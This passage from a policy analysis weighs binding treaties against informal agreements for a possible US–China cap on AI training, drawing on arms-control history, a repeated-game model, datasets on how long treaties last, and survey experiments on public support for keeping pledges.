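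Ratification might also make a promise more credible through what the political scientist James Fearon called "sinking costs" and "tying hands", a distinction Martin (2010) drew on in *International Institutions*. A president sinks costs by spending effort that only a sincere government would think worthwhile, and ties his hands by making the promise more painful to break later. A Senate campaign could do both, but a president can tie his hands without one, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters would notice if he broke it.

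A missing vote is harder to interpret than a successful one. If an American president made an AI promise informally, Chinese officials would not know whether 60 senators supported it or only 20, because neither number is enough for an Article II treaty. The president could give them better evidence by seeking ordinary majorities in both houses, a route Setear's argument also covers. Chinese leaders, by contrast, can obtain a Standing Committee vote so easily that American officials would learn little from it about the promise's support outside the leadership.

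### The 2002 US–Russian arms treaty

In November 2001, George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that the United States would cut its deployed strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. He saw no need for a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) recounts that he offered to write the promise on a piece of paper but thought a handshake would be enough. Putin welcomed the cuts but wanted a "reliable and verifiable agreement". HeraldNet's *U.S., Russia sign nuclear-arms reduction pact* reported that he wanted the US Senate and the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, to ratify a formal text.

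The Bush administration was divided over whether to accept a binding limit. Pentagon officials opposed one because they wanted to be able to enlarge the arsenal again if conditions changed. Secretary of State Colin Powell supported one, partly because he believed it would help Putin against Russian critics of his policy towards the United States. By March 2002 Bush had accepted that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us", but he had not decided whether it would be an Article II treaty or an executive agreement that both houses of Congress would approve. That month Senators Joseph Biden, a Democrat, and Jesse Helms, a Republican, wrote to insist on a treaty. Bush and Putin signed one on May 24.

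Putin got the treaty he wanted, but most of its terms were the ones Bush preferred. Russia had proposed counting the warheads that each missile and bomber could carry and destroying the launchers taken out of service. By that count, the United States would have had nearly 4,000 warheads. The final text let each country decide how to make its cuts and keep the removed warheads in storage. The treaty had fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. It had no verification measures of its own and relied on those of an earlier treaty, START I. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice.

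The limit was also due to take effect on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty expired. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, called the treaty's constraints "as flimsy as tissue paper". The New START treaty replaced it in February 2011, before the limit took effect.

Russia's insistence on a binding text supports the idea that governments value legal form and legislative approval. Once Bush agreed to a binding text, Russia gave up most of its demands on content to complete it. But Powell's reasoning suggests that Putin may have wanted the treaty as much for its effect on Russian politics as for what it revealed about American intentions. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote was also a weak test of support. The treaty required little that the Pentagon had not already planned, so the vote left open whether senators would accept more painful cuts. China could face a similar bargain if it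 demanded a binding AI treaty, since American negotiators might agree to the form but set the cap too high to have much effect.

### Promises that only coordinate

Legal form matters much less when neither side would gain by cheating. Two governments that want a hotline for AI accidents need to agree on who answers it and in what language. Once they have agreed, neither benefits from deviating. Guzman and Meyer argue that any method of settling on one rule will produce compliance in such cases, so states may as well use the easiest. Lipson thought that even an unspoken agreement could work if it covered only a few points, both sides understood them the same way and neither had a reason to break it.

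A nonbinding promise can also have some influence when the parties have more at stake. Marmor, a legal philosopher, argued in *Soft Law, Authoritative Advice, and Nonbinding Agreements* that such a promise gives each party a "presumptive reason" to comply, roughly a default reason, and makes the parties accountable to each other. A government that departs from a joint statement can expect its partner to demand an explanation. That may be enough to keep officials attending meetings or sharing reports of accidents. It is less likely to sustain a cap on training compute, because a country that secretly exceeded the cap could gain an advantage over one that respected it.

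### A repeated game with detection delays and political turnover

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs shows when restraint can survive this temptation. In each period, two governments choose whether to restrain AI development. If both restrain it, each receives R = 3. If neither does, each receives P = 1. A government that cheats while the other keeps its promise receives T = 5, and the other receives less than 1. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, the threat of permanently losing the other side's restraint can make compliance worthwhile.

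The result depends on three further quantities:

- d, the discount factor, is the present value of one unit of benefit received a period later.
- s is the chance in each period that the deal survives domestic politics. If it does not survive, both governments go back to receiving 1.
- k is the number of periods in which a government can cheat before the other detects it and stops its own restraint.

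It is simplest to count only what a government gains above the 1 it would receive without a deal. Mutual restraint brings R − P = 2 in each period that the deal lasts. A gain one period ahead is worth d × s as much as a gain today, because the government discounts the future and the deal might have ended by then. A gain two periods ahead is worth (d × s)² as much, and so on. The total value of restraint is therefore:

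(R − P) / (1 − ds)

Cheating brings T − P = 4 in each of the first k periods and nothing after that:

(T − P) × (1 − (ds)^k) / (1 − ds)

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. The denominators cancel, which leaves:

(ds)^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

The table applies this condition with d = 0.9.

| Chance of surviving each period (s) | Periods before detection (k) | (ds)^k | Value of restraint | Value of cheating | Does the deal hold? |
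|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.66 | 20.0 | 13.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 10.5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.53 | 10.5 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.43 | 10.5 | 12.0 | No |

A deal holds if it is politically secure, even when cheating takes four periods to detect, or if it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each period but detection takes only one. It fails when four-period detection is combined with a 10 percent chance of collapse. A state that cheats then benefits for four periods, and the future gains it gives up are worth less because politics might have ended the deal anyway.

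Negotiators could rescue the failing deal either with inspections that cut detection time from four periods to three, or with a ratification vote or other political support that raised the chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.94. A president who cannot get the vote therefore has more reason to negotiate for verification.

China's decision depends on the value of s that Chinese officials believe. An American president may be sincere and still fail to persuade them that the next president will keep the promise. If they expect the deal to end soon, they have less to lose by cheating now. Ratification could make them more confident, but it would not raise s to 1. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from it.

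### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the game continues after one side cheats, so that the other can respond. That may not hold for AI, where a country might use a period of secret development to gain a lead that its rival could never close. In the table's safest case for an insecure deal, with detection after one period, restraint is worth 10.5 and cheating is worth 4. If a decisive lead were worth another 100, a chance of about 7 percent of gaining it would make cheating the better choice. Faster detection would help only if it came early enough to stop the lead from forming.

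Fear of such a lead could also lower d, because leaders who think the contest will be decided soon care less about later benefits. Lipson described the same weakness in alliances. States sign them to prepare for war, but the promises are weakest when war is close, because states then discount the long-term value of a reliable reputation.

The model also omits private companies. Governments would make the promise, but companies would train most of the AI models. A company could break a cap without its government's knowledge, and the other government might treat this as deliberate cheating. Companies also have their own payoffs, so a developer that expects to earn billions from a larger AI model may lobby to end the deal, which lowers s, or hide its work from inspectors, which raises k.

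Both governments in the model know all the payoffs, but real governments would have to guess them. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* considers a government that would gain nothing by cheating but unknowingly cooperates with one that would always gain by it. Informal agreements skip the demanding steps, such as ratification, that could have shown each government which kind of partner it had. The payoffs may also change. A government might accept a cap while it expects only modest benefits from larger models, then reconsider after a breakthrough in weapons or medicine.

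Governments can also misread what they observe. Lipson cited work by Downs and Rocke showing that a state may punish a violation that never happened and so start a spiral of retaliation. He added that one side may treat its own restraint as part of a bargain while the other regards it as ordinary self-interest. For example, Chinese developers might train smaller models for a time because they lacked chips, and American officials might take this for compliance with an informal understanding. When the developers obtained more chips and trained larger models, American officials would think China had broken a promise that Chinese officials did not believe they had made.

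## What large collections of agreements show about use and durability

Setear and Martin argued that a Senate vote shows that a promise is serious. If so, treaties should last longer than agreements made without a vote. A study of nearly 8,000 binding US agreements found that they do, although its critics doubt that the vote is the reason. Another research team collected more than 3,000 nonbinding US agreements and found that nonbinding agreements were starting to outnumber binding ones.

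### The decline of the treaty

Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, reported that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump sent five in all during his first three and a half years in office. The treaties presidents did send often stalled. The Senate approved only 15 of Obama's 38 while he was president, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

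Joe Biden made three treaty submissions to the Senate in his first two years, including the one that admitted Finland and Sweden to NATO. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page lists three more: a pair of maritime boundary treaties in December 2023, an agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas a year later, and a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates six days before he left office. In August 2026 the page listed none from Trump's second term.

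Binding executive agreements have become rarer too. Bradley and colleagues cite averages of 257 a year under Clinton, 230 under Bush and 148 under Obama, and the State Department's published series contains only 62 for 2022. So presidents have not simply replaced treaties with binding executive agreements.

When presidents sent the Senate two dozen treaties a year, Chinese officials might have asked why an important promise was not among them. Presidents now make almost all their international promises informally, so a foreign government can learn little from the lack of a treaty about how serious an AI promise is.

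### Three thousand nonbinding agreements

The government had no central record of its nonbinding agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases. The first contains more than 800 joint statements and communiqués issued by the White House and the State Department, mostly since the early 1990s. The second contains more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which were much harder to find. The team examined 82 agencies and offices, but only 11 had substantial collections online. It then filed freedom of information requests with 23 agencies and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security for their records. Research assistants coded each document by features such as subject and whether it expressly disclaimed legal force. The team also searched the texts for set phrases to identify the kinds of promises they contained.

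The collection is the largest of its kind, but it is not a random sample. The Pentagon identified about 6,000 documents that might fit the request and had released only several hundred by May 2023. A government lawyer told Goldsmith that the Pentagon makes "many hundreds and hundreds" of nonbinding agreements every year. Defence agreements are therefore probably the most underrepresented, which limits what the data can show about military AI.

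Governments make nonbinding promises on much the same subjects as binding ones. Defence accounts for 28 percent of the joint statements and 25 percent of binding executive agreements. Science, space and technology account for 13 percent of the joint statements, and nonproliferation for 7 percent. The formal nonbinding agreements most often concern finance and trade (24 percent) and environment and energy (21 percent).

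Most of the formal agreements involve fairly undemanding cooperation. About 57 percent provide for regulators to work together and 53 percent for exchanges of information. If one side stops cooperating, the other can usually stop too without having lost much. Inspections are included in 20 percent, though many of these probably concern ordinary regulation, such as checks on food and medicines.

A few promises in the database involved more money and risk. In 1997 the Defense Department pledged $10 million over four years to help Russia's atomic energy ministry modify reactors that produced plutonium. The two sides raised the sum to $51 million in 1998 and $80.8 million in 2000. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a nonbinding agreement can work as well as a binding one when governments proceed in short, repeated stages like these. Each stage limits what a government can lose before it finds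 out whether the other is doing its part.

The number of formal nonbinding agreements in the database rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. Nonbinding agreements of all types were beginning to outnumber binding ones by 2016, the last year for which the team could compare the two. Part of the rise may come from poor record-keeping, since agencies have more trouble finding older documents. But nearly all the American officials interviewed said their agencies were using nonbinding agreements more, and so did most of the experts and officials surveyed abroad. The Mexican respondent reported that 70 percent of the agreements now sent to Mexico's foreign ministry for review are nonbinding.

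The State Department must now report significant nonbinding agreements to Congress, which should eventually produce better figures. The official record is still small. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) counted 311 binding and nonbinding agreements reported between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. According to Lawfare, the second Trump administration appears to be even worse at keeping Congress and the public informed.

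### Binding words in nonbinding texts

Besides "shall", "agree" and "entry into force", the State Department advises against "will" and "agreement" in nonbinding texts. American officials use all these words anyway, as the counts by Bradley and colleagues show:

| Term | Joint statements | Formal agreements with an express disclaimer of legal force | Formal agreements without one |
|---|---|---|---|
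| will | 84% | 66% | 71% |
| agreement | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| agree | 16% | 20% | 41% |
| shall | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| enter into force | 3% | 2% | 31% |

Some uses of these words are unlikely to cause confusion. "The two leaders will meet again" would not normally be read as a treaty obligation, and "agreement" may refer to another document. The last column is more worrying because more than half of the formal agreements without a disclaimer contain "shall", and nearly a third contain "enter into force". A foreign government could reasonably take some of them for binding texts. The percentages also imply that only about 40 percent of the formal agreements contain an express disclaimer.

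A document's title can also mislead readers about its legal status. In 2012 the United States and Afghanistan issued a joint statement that the executive branch treated as binding and reported to Congress as such. If a future US–China statement said that both countries "will" limit the training of AI models, Chinese officials would learn little about its legal status from the verb, because most American joint statements use it.

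### Promises with no joint text

Both databases leave out promises without a shared text, including oral understandings, exchanges of letters and coordinated unilateral policies. Bradley and colleagues regard these as generally less significant, but the United States and China have used such forms for some of their most sensitive understandings. The 2015 cyber deal between Obama and Xi Jinping is missing from the joint-statement data because each government announced it separately. The same rule would exclude Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons and Bush and Gorbachev's parallel nuclear pledges of 1991.

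The omission probably affects more than the totals, because the missing promises could be less clear than those in the databases. Governments that cannot agree on a joint text may still disagree about what they have promised. The missing promises could also be more important, like the unwritten 1962 understanding on American missiles in Turkey. Either way, the databases are a better guide to cooperation between regulators than to private bargains between presidents.

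### How long binding agreements last

Earlier researchers mostly asked why presidents choose treaties or executive agreements, and they reached conflicting answers. Margolis studied agreements from 1943 to 1977 and thought the choice depended on the president's support in Congress. Martin studied 4,953 agreements and found that it depended on the value of the relationship, which she estimated from the size and wealth of the partner's economy and whether the deal was multilateral. Hathaway studied 3,119 agreements and attributed the choice largely to historical habit.

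In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements lasted. The study covers 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012, about 5 percent of them treaties. It relies on *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of binding agreements. Nyarko counted an agreement as having "failed" if it appeared on the list one year and was gone the next, for whatever reason.

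About 80 percent of the agreements were still in force when the study ended. Those that had ended lasted 7.3 years on average, but that figure is misleading because it leaves out the agreements that survived. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method takes into account that the surviving agreements lasted at least until the study ended. It estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that an agreement that has survived so far will end in the next period. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it was removed from the list.

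The main model gives the hazard for an agreement of age t as:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), can rise or fall as agreements age. Each x describes a feature of the agreement, such as whether it is a treaty or whether Mexico is the partner. Each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk of ending, so a negative b for treaties means they are less likely to end at any given age.

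Nyarko found in every version of the analysis that treaties were less likely to break down than executive agreements. The paper's main example is a typical agreement, defined as a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. If made in 1982 as an executive agreement, it would have had a 50 percent chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15 percent for a treaty.

Those two percentages appear to be slightly wrong. They match the paper's estimates of cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period and is not itself a probability. Two successive years with a 50 percent risk add up to 100 percent, yet a quarter of agreements would survive both. The standard conversion is:

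chance of having ended = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

A cumulative hazard of 0.5 gives an executive agreement a 39 percent chance of having ended, and 0.15 gives a treaty a 14 percent chance. The paper's survival curves show nearly the same figures, 40 and 14 percent. The gap is smaller than the headline suggests, but the executive agreement is still almost three times as likely to have ended.

### What the controls can rule out

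Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements even after controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, divided government and the president's support in the Senate. These differences alone therefore do not explain the gap. The controls were needed because presidents might use treaties for subjects or partners where agreements last longer anyway. For example, 94 percent of extradition agreements in the data are treaties, compared with 1 percent of defence agreements.

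The controls help less with differences between two agreements on the same subject. Suppose a president made two tax agreements with Germany and sent only one to the Senate. That one might have been more important to both countries, or they might have meant it to last longer. Any resulting difference in lifespan would appear in the model as an effect of the treaty form. The comparison for defence is especially uncertain because so few defence agreements are treaties that the estimate for a defence treaty rests mainly on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

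*Treaties in Force* also does not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress authorised. By older estimates, sole agreements make up only 5 to 6 percent of the total. To test whether they explained why treaties lasted longer, Nyarko removed up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, as if those were the sole agreements. Treaties still lasted longer. The study therefore mostly compares treaties with agreements that have some basis in an act of Congress. A binding AI promise that rested on the president's powers alone might be more or less durable than either.

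If treaties last longer because presidents must work hard to win Senate approval, their advantage over executive agreements should be largest when the president has little support there. The results lean that way. At any given age, a treaty's risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president's support was weak at signing, and about 31 percent when it was stronger. But Nyarko called this evidence preliminary. The president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats, so winning two thirds of the Senate was difficult throughout the period.

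Nyarko also suggests that treaties could be more reliable even if winning the Senate vote took no political effort. If a president consistently uses treaties for the most serious promises, other governments come to expect this, and the president then has a reason to protect that reputation. Nyarko compares the treaty to a child's "pinky promise", which other children trust because those who make one usually keep it. On this account, a US president and China's leaders could give special weight to some other form, such as a statement signed by both leaders, if they reserved it for promises they meant to keep. They would first need a record of kept promises, which a new agreement on AI would lack.

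### When an ending is a success

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant an agreement to last. For example, START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet strategic weapons, counts as a failure in Nyarko's data, even though it expired in December 2009 at the end of its planned 15-year term and was later replaced by New START.

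Many executive agreements are short by design. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States supplied farm products to Taiwan under four successive agreements, adjusting the goods and amounts as conditions changed. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation lasted the whole decade. Koremenos notes that Nyarko's data contain many similar farm agreements.

An end date can also make a deal possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to keep prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and did not want permanent quotas. They could all accept a temporary agreement because they could renegotiate it later. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. A limit on AI training could raise the same problem. If Chinese officials expected to have many more chips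 in five years, they might accept a two-year cap but refuse a permanent one. Successive two-year caps that both countries respected would look like repeated failures in Nyarko's data.

To test how common this is, Koremenos used a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The American executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date. Nyarko partly answers the objection by controlling for subject, comparing farm agreements with other farm agreements, for example. But these controls don't account for differences in planned length between treaties and executive agreements on the same subject.

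Nyarko argues in defence that an end date can itself be a sign of doubt about reliability. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, replied that nobody can tell how much doubt went into a particular date, or which party had it. An agreement can also last a long time without being strong, and *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. Only a withdrawal by the United States reflects directly on American reliability, but an agreement may instead have ended because the other party withdrew or because the two replaced it with a better one.

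How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of how much it demands. The convention against racial discrimination remains in force for the United States, but Koremenos argues that it required less change in American behaviour than the temporary coffee agreements did.

### Which promises become treaties

If treaties are more reliable, the reason may be something other than the Senate vote. Swaine suggests that presidents may choose the treaty form when they already expect approval, while senators may demand it for agreements with large benefits or drawbacks. Such agreements might last longer whatever their form. By contrast, an executive agreement based on an existing statute can lapse, or the parties can renegotiate it, without anyone in Congress having to act.

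Swaine also checked three cases in which foreign governments had supposedly insisted on a treaty. In two of them, both arms agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia, American senators had demanded the treaty form. In the third, the Philippines wanted both its own senate and the US Senate to consider a new agreement on American military bases. The United States resisted a vote in its Senate, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement. Foreign governments seldom seem to demand a two-thirds vote in the US Senate specifically.

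Sending an AI agreement to the Senate would not necessarily make it last as long as past treaties. If presidents tend to submit agreements that already have broad support, that support may be why treaties are less likely to end. An AI treaty that barely passed could be more likely to end than the average treaty, while an executive agreement that both parties liked could last for decades.

### Durability and compliance

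Neither study measured whether governments kept their promises. Nyarko chose lifespan partly because compliance is hard to define and verify, and even harder to compare between a tax treaty and a nuclear one. An agreement can stay on the State Department's list for years while a government secretly breaks it. If the United States and China signed a binding cap on AI training and both cheated, the cap could still rank among the most durable agreements in the data.

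*Treaties in Force* also excludes nonbinding agreements, so Nyarko's percentages do not apply to a joint statement or a pair of parallel pledges. Officials' reasons for choosing nonbinding agreements make it hard to compare how long these last with how long executive agreements do. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division told Bradley and colleagues that the division tends to use nonbinding memoranda with China, Russia and other countries where trust is less developed. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said her agency prefers them because it may lose the funding it needs to carry them out. If nonbinding agreements failed more often than executive agreements, the cause could be weak trust or uncertain budgets rather than their legal form.

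Even a high rate of compliance would be weak evidence about AI agreements, since a government that faithfully shares data on medicines might still cheat on a cap that restricted its most valuable models. Evidence on whether governments would obey such a cap has to come from cases where they had to give up something important to keep their promises.

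## What surveys and experiments show about public and legislative support

A president who avoids a ratification vote does not need senators' support but may lose some public support. Public opinion can also discourage a president from later breaking an agreement, but it would do little to protect a nonbinding one on AI if voters care only about legally binding promises. Political scientists have studied both effects, mostly with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a story and researchers compare their answers. Nearly all the respondents were American, and few of the stories concerned AI.

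### What presidents concede to win ratification

Presidents who seek a Senate vote often have to give senators something in return. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that dovish presidents have to give more than hawkish ones. They built a formal model and compared it with four agreements on strategic nuclear arms, two signed by Republican presidents and two by Democrats.

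The model has three main actors: the president, the senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a senator with expert knowledge of defence who may endorse the deal. The president and the expert know whether the adversary will keep its side of the bargain, but the deciding senator does not. Each of them values military spending according to the formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the same share for the adversary. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the American share of what the two states are competing over, weighted by g, which is higher for hawks.

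A hypothetical example shows why a dove has trouble convincing senators. Suppose the United States spends 30 percent and the adversary 16 percent, and a treaty would cut both by five percentage points.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, adversary complies | Treaty, adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.8) | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Hawk (g = 2) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.97 |

A hawkish president benefits from a treaty only if the adversary complies, so senators can infer from a hawk's signature that the treaty is safe. They can infer little from the signature of a dovish president, who benefits either way. An endorsement from a hawkish expert would reassure them, and the president can win it with a concession, such as more money for weapons the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still learn from an endorsement won this way, because the expert would have demanded a larger concession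 for a treaty the adversary was going to break.

The four cases fit this account fairly well. Richard Nixon promised new submarines and bombers to win military support for the 1972 SALT agreements, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. George W. Bush conceded very little for his 2002 treaty with Russia. Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II, the 1979 successor to Nixon's agreements. Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat, wanted real growth in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4 percent in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on ratification.

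Barack Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, and that November he raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican he had been courting, withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effect of circumstances. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 than in 1972, and worse in 2010 than in 2002, so a hawk might also have had to concede more to win ratification in the later years. Senators had become more partisan by 2010 too. Kreps and colleagues accept that their model cannot distinguish a senator who distrusts a treaty from one who wants to deny the president a victory. They expect polarisation to increase the concessions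 that Democrats in particular must make to win ratification, and to make executive agreements more attractive to them.

To get an AI treaty ratified, a president might have to promise more spending on military AI that the treaty did not limit. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might object if the extra money went into the technology it had agreed to restrain. An informal deal would avoid that problem, though it would also lack the public backing of a hawkish senator. Ratification could also require larger concessions than it did for nuclear arms treaties, because few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas AI companies would lobby senators and could offer them expert advice of their own.

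The model leaves out how foreign governments interpret a ratification vote. In the model, the adversary accepts any treaty with deep enough American cuts, so it cannot show whether Chinese officials would trust a promise more because the Senate had approved it, and neither can experiments on American voters.

### How voters judge presidents who act alone

*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2018) tested whether voters care how a president gets a policy adopted. About 1,700 American adults read about three hypothetical presidential candidates. One wanted to allow medical marijuana, another to cut corporate taxes, and the third to send troops to Eastern Europe to deter a Russian invasion. Some respondents read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others that they would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". A control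 group read nothing about the method.

Acting alone reduced support for the marijuana candidate by 12 percentage points compared with passing a bill, and for the tax candidate by 9 points. Support for the candidate who wanted to send troops fell by only 3 points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Approval of how that candidate handled the issue fell by 6 points, about half the drop for taxes and a third of the drop for marijuana. Voters may therefore give presidents more freedom to act alone in foreign policy, but a single example is weak evidence, and a troop deployment is very different from a promise to limit AI. On all three issues, respondents were much less likely to believe that a candidate who acted alone respected the rule of law.

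People who agreed with a candidate's policy reacted most strongly to how the candidate would pursue it, because those who opposed the policy disliked the candidate whatever the method. A president who made an informal AI deal could therefore lose some goodwill among the voters who most wanted limits on AI.

A president without 67 votes in the Senate, however, must choose between an informal deal and no deal. Reeves and Rogowski, in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict* (2022), tested a comparison closer to this one and found that, in three policy areas, respondents still preferred a president who accepted the status quo to one who acted alone.

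In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) surveyed more than 8,000 American adults during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no such penalty for acting alone. Respondents judged policies no differently when the president adopted them unilaterally than when they went through Congress. An AI disaster might make voters similarly indifferent to how a policy is adopted, but a president who acted before any disaster could not count on this.

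*Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five experiments in national surveys, in which public support for unilateral presidential action fell when members of Congress objected to it, whether on constitutional or policy grounds. A president might therefore lose less support by consulting senators from both parties before making an agreement, even without asking them to vote on it.

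None of these experiments tested an international agreement, and they gave respondents little information about results. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, based on a survey before the 2020 election, criticises earlier experiments for not separating a president's position, method and results. Voters might stop caring about the lack of a legislative vote once an AI deal had visibly worked, or hold it against the president if the deal failed.

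### Whether voters want a nonbinding promise kept

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a useful test of voluntary promises, because each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no penalty for missing it. In late 2018, Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the country's next decision about the agreement. Some read that the United States had joined and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years, while others read that it had refused to join.

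Everyone then compared three policies in pairs. One would cut emissions by 25 percent and cost the average household $32 a month. A second would cut them by 10 percent and cost $10 a month, and the third would do nothing. The table shows the percentage who preferred the more ambitious policy in each pair.

| Choice | No pledge | Pledge to cut 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% cut rather than nothing | 64 | 78 |
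| 25% cut rather than 10% cut | 36 | 65 |
| 10% cut rather than nothing | 74 | 75 |

The pledge raised support for the 25 percent cut over the cheaper 10 percent cut from a clear minority to a clear majority. Among Republicans, it raised support for a 25 percent cut over no cut from 46 to 66 percent. It had almost no effect on the choice between a 10 percent cut and no cut, both of which would have broken the pledge.

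A second experiment with 1,574 people varied the cost of the deeper cut. At $64 a month, a pledge raised the share who preferred it to the 10 percent cut from 27 to 63 percent. At $128 a month, a pledge raised that share from 19 to 45 percent. A pledge can thus persuade many people to accept a cost they would otherwise reject, though support at the higher cost still fell short of a majority.

A weak pledge can also reduce support for stronger policy. In a third experiment, with 1,248 people, 36 percent preferred the 25 percent emissions cut to the 10 percent cut without a pledge, but only 28 percent did after a pledge to cut emissions by 10 percent. If the United States and China set a loose cap on AI training, voters might come to see that level as good enough. An overly ambitious pledge was also less effective than a moderate one. After a 30 percent pledge, which neither policy would have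 met, 57 percent preferred the 25 percent cut, compared with 65 percent after a 25 percent pledge.

These results probably exaggerate how much a real promise would influence voters. People in the pledge group read which policies would honour the promise and which would violate it. Few voters would get such a clear explanation of whether a training run had broken an AI agreement.

### Whether legal status makes a difference

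Tingley and Tomz also told a random part of their sample, but not the rest, that the Paris Agreement was voluntary. This made no difference to people's answers. Voters may not care about penalties, or those who were not told may have assumed that the agreement had none. An agreement can also be legally binding without penalties for a breach, so this was only an indirect test of legal status.

An experiment on torture came closer to varying legal status alone. Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?* describes Wallace's 2010 survey of 6,101 people, which separated the three features Abbott and Snidal used to judge how hard an agreement is. Wallace found that binding status made little difference to American attitudes, while precision and third-party enforcement mattered much more.

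If the same is true of AI, a president could build public support for compliance by making an informal deal specific and letting an independent body judge breaches. Legal status alone would add little. But people are unlikely to have moral views about training compute as strong as their views about torture, and they may look to the law for guidance on an unfamiliar technical subject. The results also do not show how much legal status matters to senators, companies or foreign governments.

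### Criticism from abroad

The force of a voluntary promise depends heavily on whether other governments can embarrass a country that breaks it. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four more experiments on the Paris Agreement that tested this. In the first, 2,884 American adults read that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent and had then passed laws to achieve the full cut, passed laws to achieve only a 5 percent cut, or passed no such laws. Half of them also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". The table shows the percentage who approved of the government's actions.

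| What the government did | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17 | 16 |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64 | 42 |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73 | 70 |

Without foreign criticism, a government that delivered a fifth of what it had promised got most of the credit it would have received for full compliance. Full compliance would have raised its approval by only 9 points, compared with about 30 points when other countries criticised it for falling short. Criticism had little effect on approval of a government that did nothing, since most respondents already disapproved.

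The experiment cannot show how much of that disapproval came from the broken promise, because every participant read that the United States had made a pledge, and many would have disliked inaction on climate change without one. Chaudoin (2012) points out that voters are likely to have strong views on a policy itself, apart from whether it keeps an earlier commitment. Someone who wants American companies to build the most powerful models might welcome the end of an AI cap even if ending it broke a promise.

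Governments can also limit the damage from criticism. When the US government in the story apologised and promised to do more, criticism of the 5 percent cut reduced approval by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle helped little. Tingley and Tomz found no significant difference between the effects of criticism from allies and from other countries, which is encouraging for a deal with China. Respondents' party mattered more than the source of the criticism, as criticism of the 5 percent cut reduced approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

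Some participants in climate negotiations also believe in this kind of pressure. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 percent of a sample of more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for UN climate conferences supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts. Such comparisons need good information, which may be harder to get for AI. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions, but they may not know about a secret AI training run, and a government that suspects one may be unable to prove it. Chinese criticism would have less effect on American voters if the White House could plausibly deny the breach.

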